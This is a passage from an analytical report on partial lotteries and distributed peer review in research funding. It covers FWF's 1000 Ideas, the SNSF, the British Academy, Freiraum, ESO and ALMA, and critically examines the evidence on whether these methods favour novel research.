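Röbbecke and Simon used surveys and 37 interviews. They conclude that the partly random procedure in particular improves the chances of unconventional and risky research, but their evidence is what the winners thought.

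Mutz and colleagues argue that funders must first decide how to measure boldness and risk, and note that the foundation had not set criteria for judging whether "Experiment!" had succeeded. They propose following the winners and losers of both the jury's selection and the draw over several years. Applicants would have to agree to provide data when they applied, so that the evaluation would also include the losers. They expect that even this study, with only 30 to 40 grants a year, would probably be too small for reliable results.

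## Did Austria's lottery favour novel research?

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF), Austria's main public funder of basic research, runs a scheme called 1000 Ideas that closely resembles "Experiment!". An evaluation that FWF commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis is the most direct attempt so far to measure a lottery's effect on novelty. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the draw makes applicants with more novel publication records more likely to be funded. But a fair draw can't produce the figures behind this conclusion, which probably reflect chance and gaps in the data.

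### How 1000 Ideas chooses projects

1000 Ideas offers small grants for radically new ideas at an early stage. FWF's *Application Guidelines 1000 Ideas* (2024) limit each grant to between €50,000 and €175,000 over 6 to 24 months. Project leaders must already have at least a half-time job at an Austrian institution, and the grants don't pay for PhD students, so a failed project should do little damage to anyone's career.

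Applicants describe their project anonymously in up to seven pages. They may cite at most 15 publications, no more than a fifth of them their own. They must also explain what could go wrong and what researchers would learn if it did.

Selection takes about five months:

1. FWF staff check the formal requirements.
2. Two members of FWF's Scientific Board, which consists of researchers in Austria, score each proposal from 1 to 5 for its potential to transform a field and for the soundness of its approach.
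3. An international jury of about 20 researchers reviews the top-ranked proposals and any others that its members want to consider. It decides which are worth funding and chooses some of these outright.
4. The Board draws about the same number of winners from the rest of the fundable pool.

FWF leaves its jury's choices out of the lottery, whereas the Volkswagen Foundation included them. FWF does not tell winners whether the jury chose them or they won the draw.

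*The experimental research funder's handbook* reports that FWF received 401 applications in the first round and returned 95 without review. The Board sent 122 of the other 306 to the second stage. The jury judged 43 of these worth funding and chose 12 outright, and the Board drew another 12 by lot from the remaining 31. Reviewers had therefore rejected 86% of the reviewed proposals before the draw, the same share that the Volkswagen Foundation eliminated in 2017.

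In the five rounds up to 2025, FWF awarded 107 grants from 1,135 applications, a success rate of about 9%. Vingre and colleagues also give a rate of about 7.5%, which probably includes applications that FWF returned unreviewed. For example, FWF (2025) counted 247 applications for 2025, while the evaluation included 222.

### The evidence that the lottery favours novelty

Vingre and colleagues estimated how an applicant's chance of funding varied with five features of their earlier papers, separately for applicants who entered the lottery and those who did not. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of funding changed when a feature was one standard deviation higher, with standard errors in brackets.

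| Feature of the applicant's past papers | Outside the lottery | Lottery entries |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, adjusted for field | −0.2 (0.9) | −15.8 (6.6) |
| "Novel interdisciplinarity" | −2.0 (0.9) | +10.5 (5.1) |
| Disruption index | −0.4 (2.0) | +52.6 (27.6) |
| Text distance from earlier work | −2.0 (1.1) | +3.3 (8.7) |
| Citations in policy documents | −38.0 (14.6) | −30.9 (57.0) |

The main result, in the second row, is that a higher score for novel interdisciplinarity went with a 2-point lower chance of funding outside the lottery but a 10.5-point higher chance among lottery entries. Vingre and colleagues conclude that the lottery gives less weight to past citations and more to novelty. They describe these results as only indicative, because few applications reached the lottery. Vingre repeats the conclusion in *Funding high-risk research* without mentioning the small numbers.

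The claim that the lottery reduced reliance on citations doesn't fit the table. Outside the lottery, applicants' past citations made almost no difference to their chances, so there was little reliance to reduce. This is expected when reviewers can't see who the applicants are.

### Why a fair draw cannot produce these results

An applicant's publication record can't affect the result of a fair draw, so the true values in the right-hand column should all be zero. There is no obvious reason to think the draw was unfair. In the first round, FWF ran it live in a Board meeting, using software and a list that showed only the proposals' numbers and titles.

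Chance is one possible explanation. Two of the five lottery estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level. If the five tests were independent, two or more would be significant by chance only about 2% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the measures overlap and standard errors from small groups tend to be unreliable. The disruption estimate shows how unstable these results are, since it implies that a modest difference in past papers could raise someone's chance of winning a random draw by 53 percentage points.

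The problem may also lie in the data. The evaluation's technical appendix does not give the number of lottery entries or define "Selected in Lottery", the label for this group in the analysis. If the label covered only the winners of the draw, everyone in the group would have been funded and the model could not have produced an estimate. The group must therefore include some losers, but probably not many.

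The published coefficients allow a rough check. In this kind of model, if p is the typical chance of success in a group,

change in the chance of funding ≈ coefficient × p × (1 − p)

For novel interdisciplinarity among lottery entries, the coefficient is 0.594 and the change is 0.105. Dividing the change by the coefficient gives a p(1 − p) of about 0.18, so either about a quarter or about three quarters of the entries won.

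The evaluation's survey suggests that about 72% of the entries in the draw won. Of the 63 winners who answered a question about risk, the jury had chosen 30 outright and the other 33 had won the draw. The survey's lottery group had 39 people, so at most six of them had lost. Winners were about twice as likely as losers to answer the survey (62% against 29%), and adjusting for this gives roughly 53 winners and 21 losers in the draw.

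But the first round alone had 19 losers, and only 39% of its lottery entries won. There are two possible explanations, and either could make the estimates misleading:

- The pools in later rounds may have been barely larger than the number of grants, so that almost everyone in them won. If these later entrants also happened to draw on more fields, the combined data would link interdisciplinarity with winning even though every draw was fair. Comparing applicants only within the same round would solve this problem. Vingre and colleagues say that they account for application rounds, but the tables for the lottery model don't list this adjustment.
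- The data may leave out many losers. For anyone who ever won a 1000 Ideas grant, the researchers kept only the first successful application. A researcher who lost the draw in 2021 and won in 2022 would therefore appear only as a winner. Lottery losers are especially likely to disappear in this way, because they are the only rejected applicants whom FWF allows to resubmit in the next round. If those who tried again had different publication records from those who gave up, the remaining losers would no longer be a fair comparison group.

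Missing publication data could add to the distortion. Of the 1,071 applications in the cleaned data, only 780 were used to estimate interdisciplinarity and 686 to estimate disruption.

FWF could settle much of this by publishing the size of each pool and comparing everyone who entered the same draw. In its response to the evaluation, FWF promises to set criteria in advance for using the draw and to report on its use afterwards.

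### What the other figure shows

The figure for applicants outside the lottery is more believable because it reflects reviewers' decisions. It mostly compares proposals the jury chose outright with proposals that reviewers rejected. The penalty is fairly large in relative terms, since the chance of being funded outright was about 6% and a 2-point drop would cut it by about a third.

This penalty probably reflects breadth more than novelty. Despite its name, novel interdisciplinarity measures the range of scientific fields a paper cites. Of the two measures closer to novelty, text distance also had a penalty of 2 points, but it was not significant at the 5% level, and the disruption index made no clear difference.

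All these measures describe the applicants' past papers, not their proposals. Since the proposals were anonymous, reviewers presumably did not judge the papers directly. But researchers who have published across fields may write proposals that cross fields, and reviewers may find these less convincing. The survey weakly supports this explanation. Among winners, 40% strongly agreed that their project offered new interdisciplinary perspectives, compared with 49% of unfunded applicants, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

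Anonymity is also imperfect. One Board member told the evaluators that only seven other people could do the same kind of work. This member had tried to guess who two of the applicants were and got one right. The international jury knows fewer people in Austria and is not allowed to look applicants up online.

The draw helped interdisciplinary researchers only if they were more common in the remaining pool than among the jury's outright choices. A penalty of 2 points, even if real, would not show this, because the estimate leaves out the pool. FWF, like the Volkswagen Foundation, could find out by scoring the proposals themselves and comparing the two groups.

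### Did the jury avoid risky projects?

The closest the evaluation comes to such a comparison is a survey question about risk. Applicants said whether their project had been a risky idea with a significant chance of failure. Strong agreement was most common among those whom the jury had funded outright:

| Result of the application | Strongly agreed that the idea was risky | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
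| Funded outright | 57% | 30 |
| Entered the lottery | 46% | 39 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 40% | 219 |

If these answers are accurate, the jury favoured risky projects, and replacing its choices with projects drawn by lottery would have made the funded set slightly less risky. Supporters of lotteries usually expect the opposite. But the numbers are small, so the 11-point gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

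Winners might also exaggerate the risk because they know that FWF values it. This could help explain why they reported more risk than rejected applicants. It is less likely to explain the gap in reported risk between the jury's choices and the lottery entries, because most of the lottery respondents had also won and did not know how FWF had selected them.

The question measures risk rather than novelty. In another survey question, nearly everyone said their ideas, perspectives or methods were novel or unconventional. 86% of winners and 84% of unfunded applicants strongly agreed, so the answers are little help in judging which proposals were more novel.

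The jury's interest in risk may come from its instructions. FWF asks reviewers to judge whether an idea could challenge an established field and whether the applicant has described what could be learned from failure. One Board member said that FWF funds projects despite their risk, because the possible gain is large. After the first round, the jury thought the applications were somewhat conservative and safer than it had expected.

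### Did the scheme change what researchers proposed?

The scheme as a whole seems to have had a considerable application effect. Among winners, 48% said that their idea was entirely new and that the 1000 Ideas call had prompted it, as did 44% of unfunded applicants. Most of the others already had an idea but had never applied for funding for it. Applicants may overstate how new their ideas were, but the unfunded ones had less reason to please FWF.

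The lottery itself probably contributed little to this. Only 16% of winners and 18% of unfunded applicants agreed that knowing about it had influenced their decision to apply, and about the same shares said it had influenced how they prepared their proposal. By comparison, a quarter of New Zealand applicants said a lottery had affected their approach. Many Austrian applicants may not have known about the lottery, since only 60% of winners and 48% of unfunded applicants strongly agreed that they were aware of it when they applied.

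Anonymity had more influence. About a third of applicants said it had affected how they prepared their proposal, though some may have meant only that they had to remove identifying details. All the postdoctoral researchers the evaluators interviewed thought anonymous review had helped them.

Interviewees also valued being able to apply without strong preliminary results. One project leader said no other funder would have supported their project, which applied a new technology to a new disease, because other funders expect preliminary experiments and expertise in both areas. After the first round, a Board member noted that none of the biomedical proposals she had reviewed contained preliminary results, unlike applications to FWF's other schemes.

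### What happened to the funded research?

Vingre and colleagues also compared the papers that applicants published in the three years before and after FWF's decision. They measured how much each outcome changed among funded applicants and subtracted the change among unfunded ones. This removes any constant difference between the groups and any trend that affects both.

Interdisciplinarity rose by 0.027 more among funded applicants than among unfunded ones, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The two groups had followed similar trends before the decision, which makes it more plausible that the grants caused the difference. But there was no clear effect on disruption or on semantic novelty, the evaluation's term for text distance. The funded researchers seem to have drawn on a slightly wider range of fields, but their papers don't seem to have departed further from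 existing work.

The researchers found a similar rise when they compared 1000 Ideas winners with winners of FWF's standard grants (Principal Investigator projects), but the evidence was weaker, significant only at the 10% level.

Funded 1000 Ideas researchers also had a wider spread of citations than researchers with standard grants. After adjustment for researchers' usual citation levels and general trends, the standard deviation was 3.01 for 1000 Ideas and 2.45 for standard grants. Vingre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scheme supports riskier research.

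The results for unfunded applicants cast doubt on that interpretation. The gap was almost as large among them, with standard deviations of 2.97 for 1000 Ideas and 2.52 for standard grants. The evaluation treats the two groups differently because the gap was statistically significant only among funded applicants. But its similar size in both groups suggests that much of the extra spread comes from who applies to 1000 Ideas rather than from which projects it funds or what the grants do.

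About a fifth of winners (12 of 56) reported a failure, such as data that did not support a major hypothesis. However, 25 of the 56 projects were still running. Among the winners who answered yes or no, 12 of 31 (39%) reported a failure. This suggests that many projects were risky, although there is no equivalent figure for FWF's standard grants. Many of the failures also had useful results. One project leader could not answer the original question because the available methods were not advanced enough, but said that the project had improved them.

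None of these outcomes isolates the effect of the draw. Standard grants last up to four years, have no fixed budget limit and are reviewed partly on the applicant's track record. Any of these differences could affect how broad or risky the research is, as could FWF's open acceptance of failure. Comparing funded with unfunded 1000 Ideas applicants avoids some of these problems, but it measures the effect of the funding rather than of how FWF chose the winners. Vingre and colleagues don't report publication outcomes separately for the drawn projects and the jury's choices. With only about 50 grants in each group, that comparison would be about as weak as the Volkswagen Foundation's.

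## Does it matter at which stage the lottery is held?

In New Zealand, Germany and Austria, reviewers or staff rejected between 78% and 86% of proposals before the draw, so the lottery could help only ideas that had already passed this screening. Other funders hold the draw at different stages. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only among proposals at its funding line. The British Academy draws among all applications above a quality threshold, and Freiraum, a German programme for new ideas in university teaching, draws before applicants write full proposals.

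| Programme | Time of the draw | Who enters it | Awards that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNSF | After ranking | About 6% of proposals | About 9% |
| British Academy Small Research Grants | After a quality check | About 60% of applications | All |
| Freiraum | Before full proposals and review | Every eligible applicant | All, though reviewers then choose among those drawn |

### How the Swiss method picks proposals for the draw

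*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find the proposals that a panel's scores can't separate.

1. Panel members score each proposal, on a scale that ran from 1 to 6 at the time and now runs from 1 to 9.
2. A statistical model divides each score into four parts: the average of all scores, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's usual severity and random error. If a reviewer tends to score half a point below colleagues, the model adjusts for this. The adjustment matters because some members skip proposals over conflicts of interest, so not every proposal gets the same mix of strict and generous reviewers.
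3. The model estimates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is better.
4. The model also gives each proposal an interval that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank.
5. If there is money for ten grants, the funding line is the expected rank of the tenth proposal. The funder supports proposals whose whole interval is better than the line, rejects those whose whole interval is worse, and draws lots among those whose interval contains it.

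Suppose there are four proposals and money for two. After the adjustment for severity, each quality estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Proposal | Estimated quality | Expected rank | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 1.13 | 1 | Funded |
| B | 4.6 | 2.35 | 2 to 3 | Enters the draw |
| C | 4.5 | 2.57 | 2 to 3 | Enters the draw |
| D | 3.7 | 3.95 | 4 | Rejected |

A has a 92% chance of being better than B, C has a 41% chance and D has a 2% chance, so B's expected rank is 1 + 0.92 + 0.41 + 0.02 = 2.35. B is the second-best proposal, so the funding line is also 2.35. Only B's and C's intervals contain the funding line, so a lottery decides between them.

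Adjusting for each reviewer's severity can't remove a penalty that all reviewers apply to novel work. If every panel member takes a point off an unusual proposal, the model rates it as weaker. The version that Heyard and colleagues recommend also assumes equal random error for all proposals, so disagreement among reviewers doesn't in itself make a proposal more likely to enter the draw.

### The Swiss draw changes about 3% of awards

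Heyard and colleagues applied the method to 79 fellowship proposals from the SNSF's February 2020 call, which five panels had discussed. Three panels needed no draw. The other two each drew two winners from four proposals, so chance would have decided 4 of the 32 fellowships. The draws were small partly because the SNSF, knowing that lotteries are controversial, had chosen a 50% interval to limit their size.

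Draws have stayed small in practice. CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) analysed about 4,400 proposals. About 6% of them entered a draw, and 60% of these won. Of the 55 panels, 13 had no draw, while in two fellowship panels 29% of the discussed proposals entered one. Draws tended to be larger when scores were close together or panel members disagreed.

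The consultancies also checked what would have happened if the SNSF had ranked proposals by average score. Almost all the outright awards and rejections would have been the same. Of the proposals that entered a draw, about 40% would have won on average score, 45% would have lost and the rest would have tied. Since about 40% of entrants lose the draw, only about 3% of the grants to discussed proposals would have gone to different proposals under this ranking.

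The evaluation did not measure novelty, but a change this small can hardly affect it. If 10% of the projects that lost their grants through the draw were novel, compared with 20% of those that replaced them, the novel share of all grants would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. The draw might not even help that much, because in the Swiss SINERGIA scheme novel scientists were most common among the applications with the best and worst grades, not those in the middle.

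The SNSF still uses the method. Its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* says the lottery has been an option since 2021, and its *Evaluation procedure* says the responsible committee may instead fund none of the tied proposals. A much larger draw would probably be unpopular, because several panel members told the consultancies that lotteries should decide 5–10% of grants but believed they already decided 25–33%.

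### How wide should the draw be?

A lottery that covered every doubtful funding decision would be much larger than the Swiss draws, which included only a few proposals. Wang cites an analysis of Australian panel scores that simulated different sets of reviewers. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% would have missed funding in some simulations, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded in every one.

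But uncertainty alone doesn't justify a draw. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Alexander Goldberg, Giulia Fanti and Nihar Shah prove that if a funder fully trusts a model like the Swiss one, some fixed choice will always do at least as well on average as a lottery. This is because a lottery's expected result is an average over the possible choices, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. In the example above, B has a 59% chance of being better than C, while a draw between them has a 50% chance of picking the better proposal. The funder might still prefer a draw because it is fairer or avoids arguments.

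The researchers also propose a method called MERIT for funders that don't trust such probabilities. Each proposal gets a range of plausible scores. If two ranges overlap, the funder treats the order of the two proposals as unknown. MERIT then sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise how many of the best proposals the funder can expect to support under the least favourable order that the ranges allow. With one grant and two proposals whose ranges overlap, a fixed choice might be wrong, while a fair draw guarantees a 50% chance of picking the better one.

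MERIT can hold a draw where the Swiss method would not. Suppose one proposal has a best estimate of 8 and a range of 6 to 10, and another has a best estimate of 4 and a range of 1 to 7. With money for one grant, the Swiss method would fund the first outright, because the second's range doesn't reach 8. MERIT would give each a 50% chance, because the ranges overlap between 6 and 7. This seems too cautious if the funder has even a rough idea of the odds that the second proposal is better.

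For novel proposals, the choice of ranges may matter more than the choice of method. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah suggest that a range could run from a proposal's lowest score to its highest. A proposal with scores of 9, 3, 3, 3 and 3 would then have a range of 3 to 9 and might enter the draw despite its low average. They also suggest basing the ranges on experiments that measure reviewers' prejudices, including those against highly original ideas. If a funder believed that reviewers took up to one point off novel proposals, it could extend those proposals' ranges upwards by a point. Unlike the Swiss adjustment, this would counter a penalty that all reviewers share. But the funder would have to decide which proposals were novel and how large the penalty was, without a reliable estimate to work from. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah did not test whether any of these methods selects more novel work.

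A draw with sharp boundaries also creates new arbitrary cut-offs. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on scores from the SNSF and two machine learning conferences. Changing one review by a single point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score instead:

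chance of funding = slope × score + constant, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

The funder chooses the constant so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In one example with four proposals and two grants, the slope is 2 and the constant is −0.6. The best proposal is certain to win and the worst is certain to lose. The other two score 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their chances are 20% and 80%.

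This would prevent a small novelty penalty from suddenly excluding a proposal, but the penalty would still lower its chance of funding. In the example, losing 0.1 points would lower the chance of one of the middle proposals by 10 percentage points, after the funder resets the constant so that the chances still add up to two grants. In a draw with equal chances, the same loss would have no effect as long as the proposal stayed in the pool.

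### The British Academy's draw for every grant

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, by lottery since 2022. The academy's Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the academy then picks all the winners at random from those that pass.

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that more than 1,100 people applied in the latest round, compared with about 600 before the lottery. The growth was gradual. The academy's *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* reports 1,702 applications across the first two rounds, or about 850 per round. The lottery may have attracted the extra applicants, but the academy had no comparison group, so other changes over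 the same years could also explain the increase.

The mix of applicants changed too:

| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% to 19% | 11% to 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% to 4% | 2% to 3% |

Most of the change in awards seems to reflect a change in who applied. If Asian and Asian British applicants had remained as successful relative to others as before, their larger share of applications alone would have raised their share of awards to about 16%. They still received a slightly smaller share of awards than of applications. This gap may come from the quality check, since a fair draw could produce it only by chance.

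The share of awards going to independent researchers and those at institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%. The academy reports no change in the number of applications from researchers outside these three cities, so the new procedure may have helped them. But distinguishing such a small difference from chance would take about 2,500 awards in each period. Some awards also went to institutions the academy had rarely or never supported, including the universities of Abertay and Northampton.

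The academy did not measure novelty, and these figures are not a proxy for it, since a historian at a newly funded university may propose a routine project while one at Oxford proposes a very unusual one. The academy's design should help novel applications more than the Swiss one does, because losing a few marks matters less when 60% of applications pass. Whether it did depends on which applications the Fellows rejected, and nobody has studied that.

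The academy has extended the trial to 2028. Margot Finn, one of its vice-presidents, explained that three years was too short to judge the results of grants that last up to two years. In 2024, the academy also began using a similar draw for early-career seed funding.

### A lottery before anyone writes a proposal

Feliciani and colleagues list a draw before review only as a proposal, but Freiraum has used one since 2023. Luebber, Krach and colleagues at the University of Lübeck, who had already argued for this order in *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first* (2023), studied the programme. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, describe the 2024 round, which offered up to €400,000 per project:

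1. Applicants submitted 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters, of which 5,792 were eligible.
2. A lottery picked 500 of them.
3. The winners had seven weeks to write a full proposal of up to 9,000 characters, and 461 did so.
4. Two peers and a student reviewed each proposal, and a committee chose 152 to fund.

In 2022, the programme had instead accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive and then reviewed them. Women made up 41% of applicants that year and about 45% in each of the two lottery years. Their share of awards rose from 38% to about 47%.

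The increase in awards is less certain than it looks. The researchers tested only for an increase, and a standard test for a difference in either direction would not have been significant at the 5% level. The comparison is also with a first-come, first-served application process, which may have shut out people with little free time at short notice. Reviewing had also changed, with only one peer and one student reading each proposal in 2022.

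A draw before review could make the funded projects more novel even if the applicants stayed the same. It leaves fewer proposals to review, so the funder can support a larger share of those reviewed, and losing marks for novelty reduces a proposal's chance of funding proportionally less. The table shows the expected results if a funder can support 10% of applicants, 20% of proposals are novel, and reviewers take 0.4 standard deviations off each novel proposal's score.

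| Procedure | Novel share of grants | Winners' average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 11% | 1.75 |
| Tie-break lottery for a fifth of the grants | 11% | 1.72 |
| Draw among the best 60% | 16% | 0.64 |
| Draw a third of applicants, then fund the best 30% of those | 13% | 1.16 |

Holding the lottery before review raises the share of funded proposals that are novel by less than drawing among the best 60% does, because reviewers still choose the winners. But it gives up less of the quality that reviewers can detect.

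The main advantage of holding the lottery before full proposals are written is that it might reach ideas that would otherwise never become proposals. Freiraum applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on an outline and 72 hours on a full proposal. Someone who expects reviewers to dislike an unusual idea may be willing to risk 11 hours but not 72, and a lottery held after review can't help them if they never write a proposal. If their outline is drawn in an early lottery, they can write the full proposal knowing that about 30% of those drawn receive funding.

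Holding the lottery before review has drawbacks. The 2024 draw eliminated 91% of eligible ideas before anyone had judged their merits, so an exceptional idea was as likely to be lost as a poor one. Because entering takes little effort, research groups are also tempted to submit the same idea several times, and the foundation had to remove near-identical outlines.

Nobody knows whether Freiraum attracted or funded more novel ideas. The researchers studying the programme were not allowed to read the full proposals, so they could not assess quality or novelty. Reviewers reported that the proposals were about as good as they had expected. Freiraum funds teaching, for which grants are rare in Germany, so researchers who can apply elsewhere might respond differently to a lottery.

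## What did distributed review of telescope proposals test?

Distributed review recruits reviewers from among the applicants and leaves the decisions to them, whereas a lottery takes some decisions away from reviewers. Astronomers developed it because panels were struggling with the number of requests for telescope time. Their studies mostly cover workload, fairness, agreement between reviewers and the quality of comments. None of them measured whether the winning proposals were more novel.

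### Too many proposals for the panels

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) is an intergovernmental organisation that runs large telescopes in Chile. According to *Peer-review under review* (2018), it received about 900 proposals every six months, from more than 3,000 scientists. A panel typically handled about 80 of them, but Merrifield, an astronomer on one of ESO's committees, once received 113 proposals to assess in three weeks (Merrifield and Saari, 2009, *Telescope Time Without Tears*). Reading and scoring them at 20 minutes each would take almost 38 hours, and several days of meetings would follow.

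Merrifield and Saari doubted that anyone could judge the 113th proposal by the same standard as the first. They also pointed out that the system discouraged good reviewing, because people who reviewed well were given more proposals to review. As overloaded panels made less reliable decisions, applicants had a reason to submit more proposals in the hope that one would get lucky, which added to the panels' workload.

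To save time, ESO's panels stopped discussing the weakest 30% of proposals. ESO acknowledges in *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* that this made the feedback on those proposals significantly worse. ESO also found it harder to recruit panel members and to match increasingly specialised proposals with people who understood them.

### The original scheme and its reward for consensus

Merrifield and Saari proposed that applicants do the reviewing:

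1. Each applicant receives a small number of proposals, m, from their own subfield.
2. They rank these in the order they think the whole community would choose, not in their own order of preference.
3. If they miss the deadline, their own proposal is out.
4. A first place earns a proposal m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. The total points determine the overall ranking.
5. Applicants whose rankings closely match the overall one move up the list, and those whose rankings match it badly move down.

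Merrifield and Saari simulated a round with 100 applicants who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. When each applicant ranked eight proposals, the errors in the combined list were about as large as this built-in uncertainty. They therefore thought that moving an applicant up or down the list by as many as ten places would not distort the results much.

They measure how well a reviewer agrees with the community as

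agreement = 1 − (sum of the differences in rank ÷ largest possible sum)

Each difference is between a proposal's position in the reviewer's ranking and its position when the same proposals are put in the order of the overall list. For eight proposals, the differences can add up to at most 32. A ranking that matches the overall order scores 1 and a fully reversed ranking scores 0. Merrifield and Saari suggest moving applicants up if they score above 0.6 and down if they score below 0.3.

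Suppose a reviewer thinks a speculative proposal is the best of the eight but expects the community to rank it last. If the reviewer ranks it first, it is seven places out and each of the other seven is one place out. The differences add up to 14, so the reviewer scores 1 − 14/32, or 0.56, and narrowly misses the reward despite agreeing with the community about the order of the other seven. Ranking the speculative proposal last would score 1 and could lift the reviewer's own proposal by ten places.

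Merrifield and Saari saw this problem and warned of "conservative mediocrity". Their remedy was to tell all applicants to support exciting speculative proposals, so that supporting one would match the consensus. This works only if reviewers trust one another to follow the instruction. It also doesn't help a reviewer who alone sees promise in an idea.

The US National Science Foundation included a small reward for consensus in its 2013 trial. ESO and ALMA did not adopt it, so their results can't show how much such a reward harms novel proposals.

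### How ESO tested the method and uses it now

The Gemini Observatory ran an early trial in 2014 with Canadian applicants who agreed to review one another's proposals. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between their ranking and the regular committee's grades, and the two seemed to agree on the weakest proposals. The trial did not include the proposals that the committee liked best, so it couldn't show whether applicants would have picked the same top proposals.

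ESO then ran its own experiment alongside its regular panels (Patat, Kerzendorf and colleagues, 2019, *The Distributed Peer Review Experiment*). Volunteers reviewed 172 proposals, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022). ESO used machine learning to match proposals with reviewers who knew the subject, but included some non-experts in case specialists shared the same biases. Volunteers may review more carefully than people who have to take part, so the experiment could have made the method look better than it would be in regular use.

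ESO judged the experiment a success and introduced distributed review in 2022 for most proposals that asked for less than 16 hours of telescope time. These proposals made up about half of the total but only 20% of the time. *The First Results of Distributed Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2023) covers the first two rounds. In the first, 379 reviewers graded 435 proposals, and in the second, 362 reviewers graded 417. All the reviewers finished on time. Their grades were statistically similar to those panel members give before they meet.

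For these rounds, ESO matched reviewers to proposals by keywords instead of text analysis. Reviewers list their areas of expertise, applicants list the subjects of their proposals, and software looks for the best overlap. In the second round, 1% of the pairings had no keywords in common, whereas random assignment would have produced 49%. But Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025) warn in ESO's later report that a fixed list of keywords can fall behind fast-moving fields. The match may therefore be worst for proposals on new subjects. It is unclear whether this hurts them, since reviewers from outside a field gave higher scores in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues.

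Applicants generally found comments from distributed review more useful than those from panels, especially when their proposals had failed. This may be because they received up to ten separate reviews instead of one joint comment. Only about 30% of applicants answered the first survey. Applicants rated students' comments at least as useful as those of senior scientists. Senior scientists tended to give slightly worse grades, but the difference was not statistically significant.

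ESO has since expanded distributed review. When it moved from two calls a year to one, the number of proposals rose by 40%. To protect the panels, ESO raised the share of proposals going to distributed review from 50% to about 70%, according to its *Step by step guidelines for the review*. It received 1,285 proposals in that call (ESO, 2025). Panels still reviewed the larger requests, which made up 30% of the proposals but 76% of the requested time.

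Applicants no longer know in advance which procedure their proposal will go through, because ESO sets the time limit after the deadline. Proposals just above and just below the limit should therefore be similar. ESO could score these proposals for novelty and check whether panels and distributed review differ in how much they favour novel ones.

ESO also asks reviewers to give full consideration to well-designed proposals with high risk and high potential impact, even if the proposers might find nothing. This instruction resembles Merrifield and Saari's remedy, but Jerabkova and colleagues don't report whether it affects the grades.

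In 2026 ESO opened a Fast Track Channel, which relies entirely on distributed review. *ESO Fast Track Channel call 117A* (Sweet, 2026) quotes its purpose as supporting "new and timely scientific ideas" that missed the yearly call. Applicants can't resubmit proposals that failed in that call. The first round drew 244 proposals asking for about 1,970 hours, when only 460 were available (ESO, 2026). The channel might have an application effect, since astronomers can propose an idea while it is fresh, but that would come more from the speed and timing of the calls than from who reviews the proposals. New ideas in this sense also need not be novel, since the channel is open to people who missed the yearly call because they were on extended leave (Sweet, 2026).

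### What changed at ALMA

ALMA, which provides much more data, tried distributed review on 249 proposals in 2019, used it for most proposals in 2021, and has used it for all but the largest projects since 2022. Carpenter and Corvillón compared eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 proposals in total. Each round now has more than 1,000 reviewers, including, for the first time, many students and junior postdoctoral researchers.

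The table shows the main results on agreement and on the range of topics. To compare the two systems, the researchers converted panel members' scores into simulated rankings of ten proposals.

| Measure | Panels before discussion | Panels after discussion | Distributed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order | 56–57% | 63–71% | 56–57% |
| Typical spread of a proposal's ranks (standard deviation) | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.63 |
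| Proposals ranked both best and worst of ten | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| Share of ALMA's subject keywords found in the top 15% of proposals | Not reported | 87% | 87% |
| Share of 100 topics identified by software found in the top 15% | Not reported | 75% | 79% |

Reviewers therefore disagreed about as much as panel members had before they met. Two reviewers who ranked at random would agree on the order of a pair 50% of the time, so 56–57% is not much better than chance. If judgements follow a bell curve and r is the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer, then

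agreement on a pair = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An agreement of 56.5% implies a reliability (r) of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, which is within the range that Hesselberg and colleagues found for Norwegian grant reviewers. Averaging ten such judgements raises the reliability to about 0.7, compared with about 0.64 for a panel of seven that never meets. Discussion made panel members agree more, but it may not have improved their decisions, since one persuasive member can sway the rest.

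After ranking the proposals assigned to them, ALMA's reviewers can read one another's anonymous comments and revise their ranks in a second stage. They changed only 6.5% of the ranks, mostly by one place. Evaluators in the experiment by Lane and colleagues changed their scores far more often, perhaps because ALMA's reviewers see others' comments but not their ranks, and many skip the second stage.

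Most patterns in who did well also stayed the same. Applicants from Europe and North America still ranked above average, first-time applicants still ranked lowest, and results by gender did not change significantly. The most experienced applicants lost some of their advantage, but Carpenter and Corvillón attribute this mainly to anonymity. These applicants' rankings had begun to fall in 2019, when ALMA still used panels but had started to list each team's names in random order.

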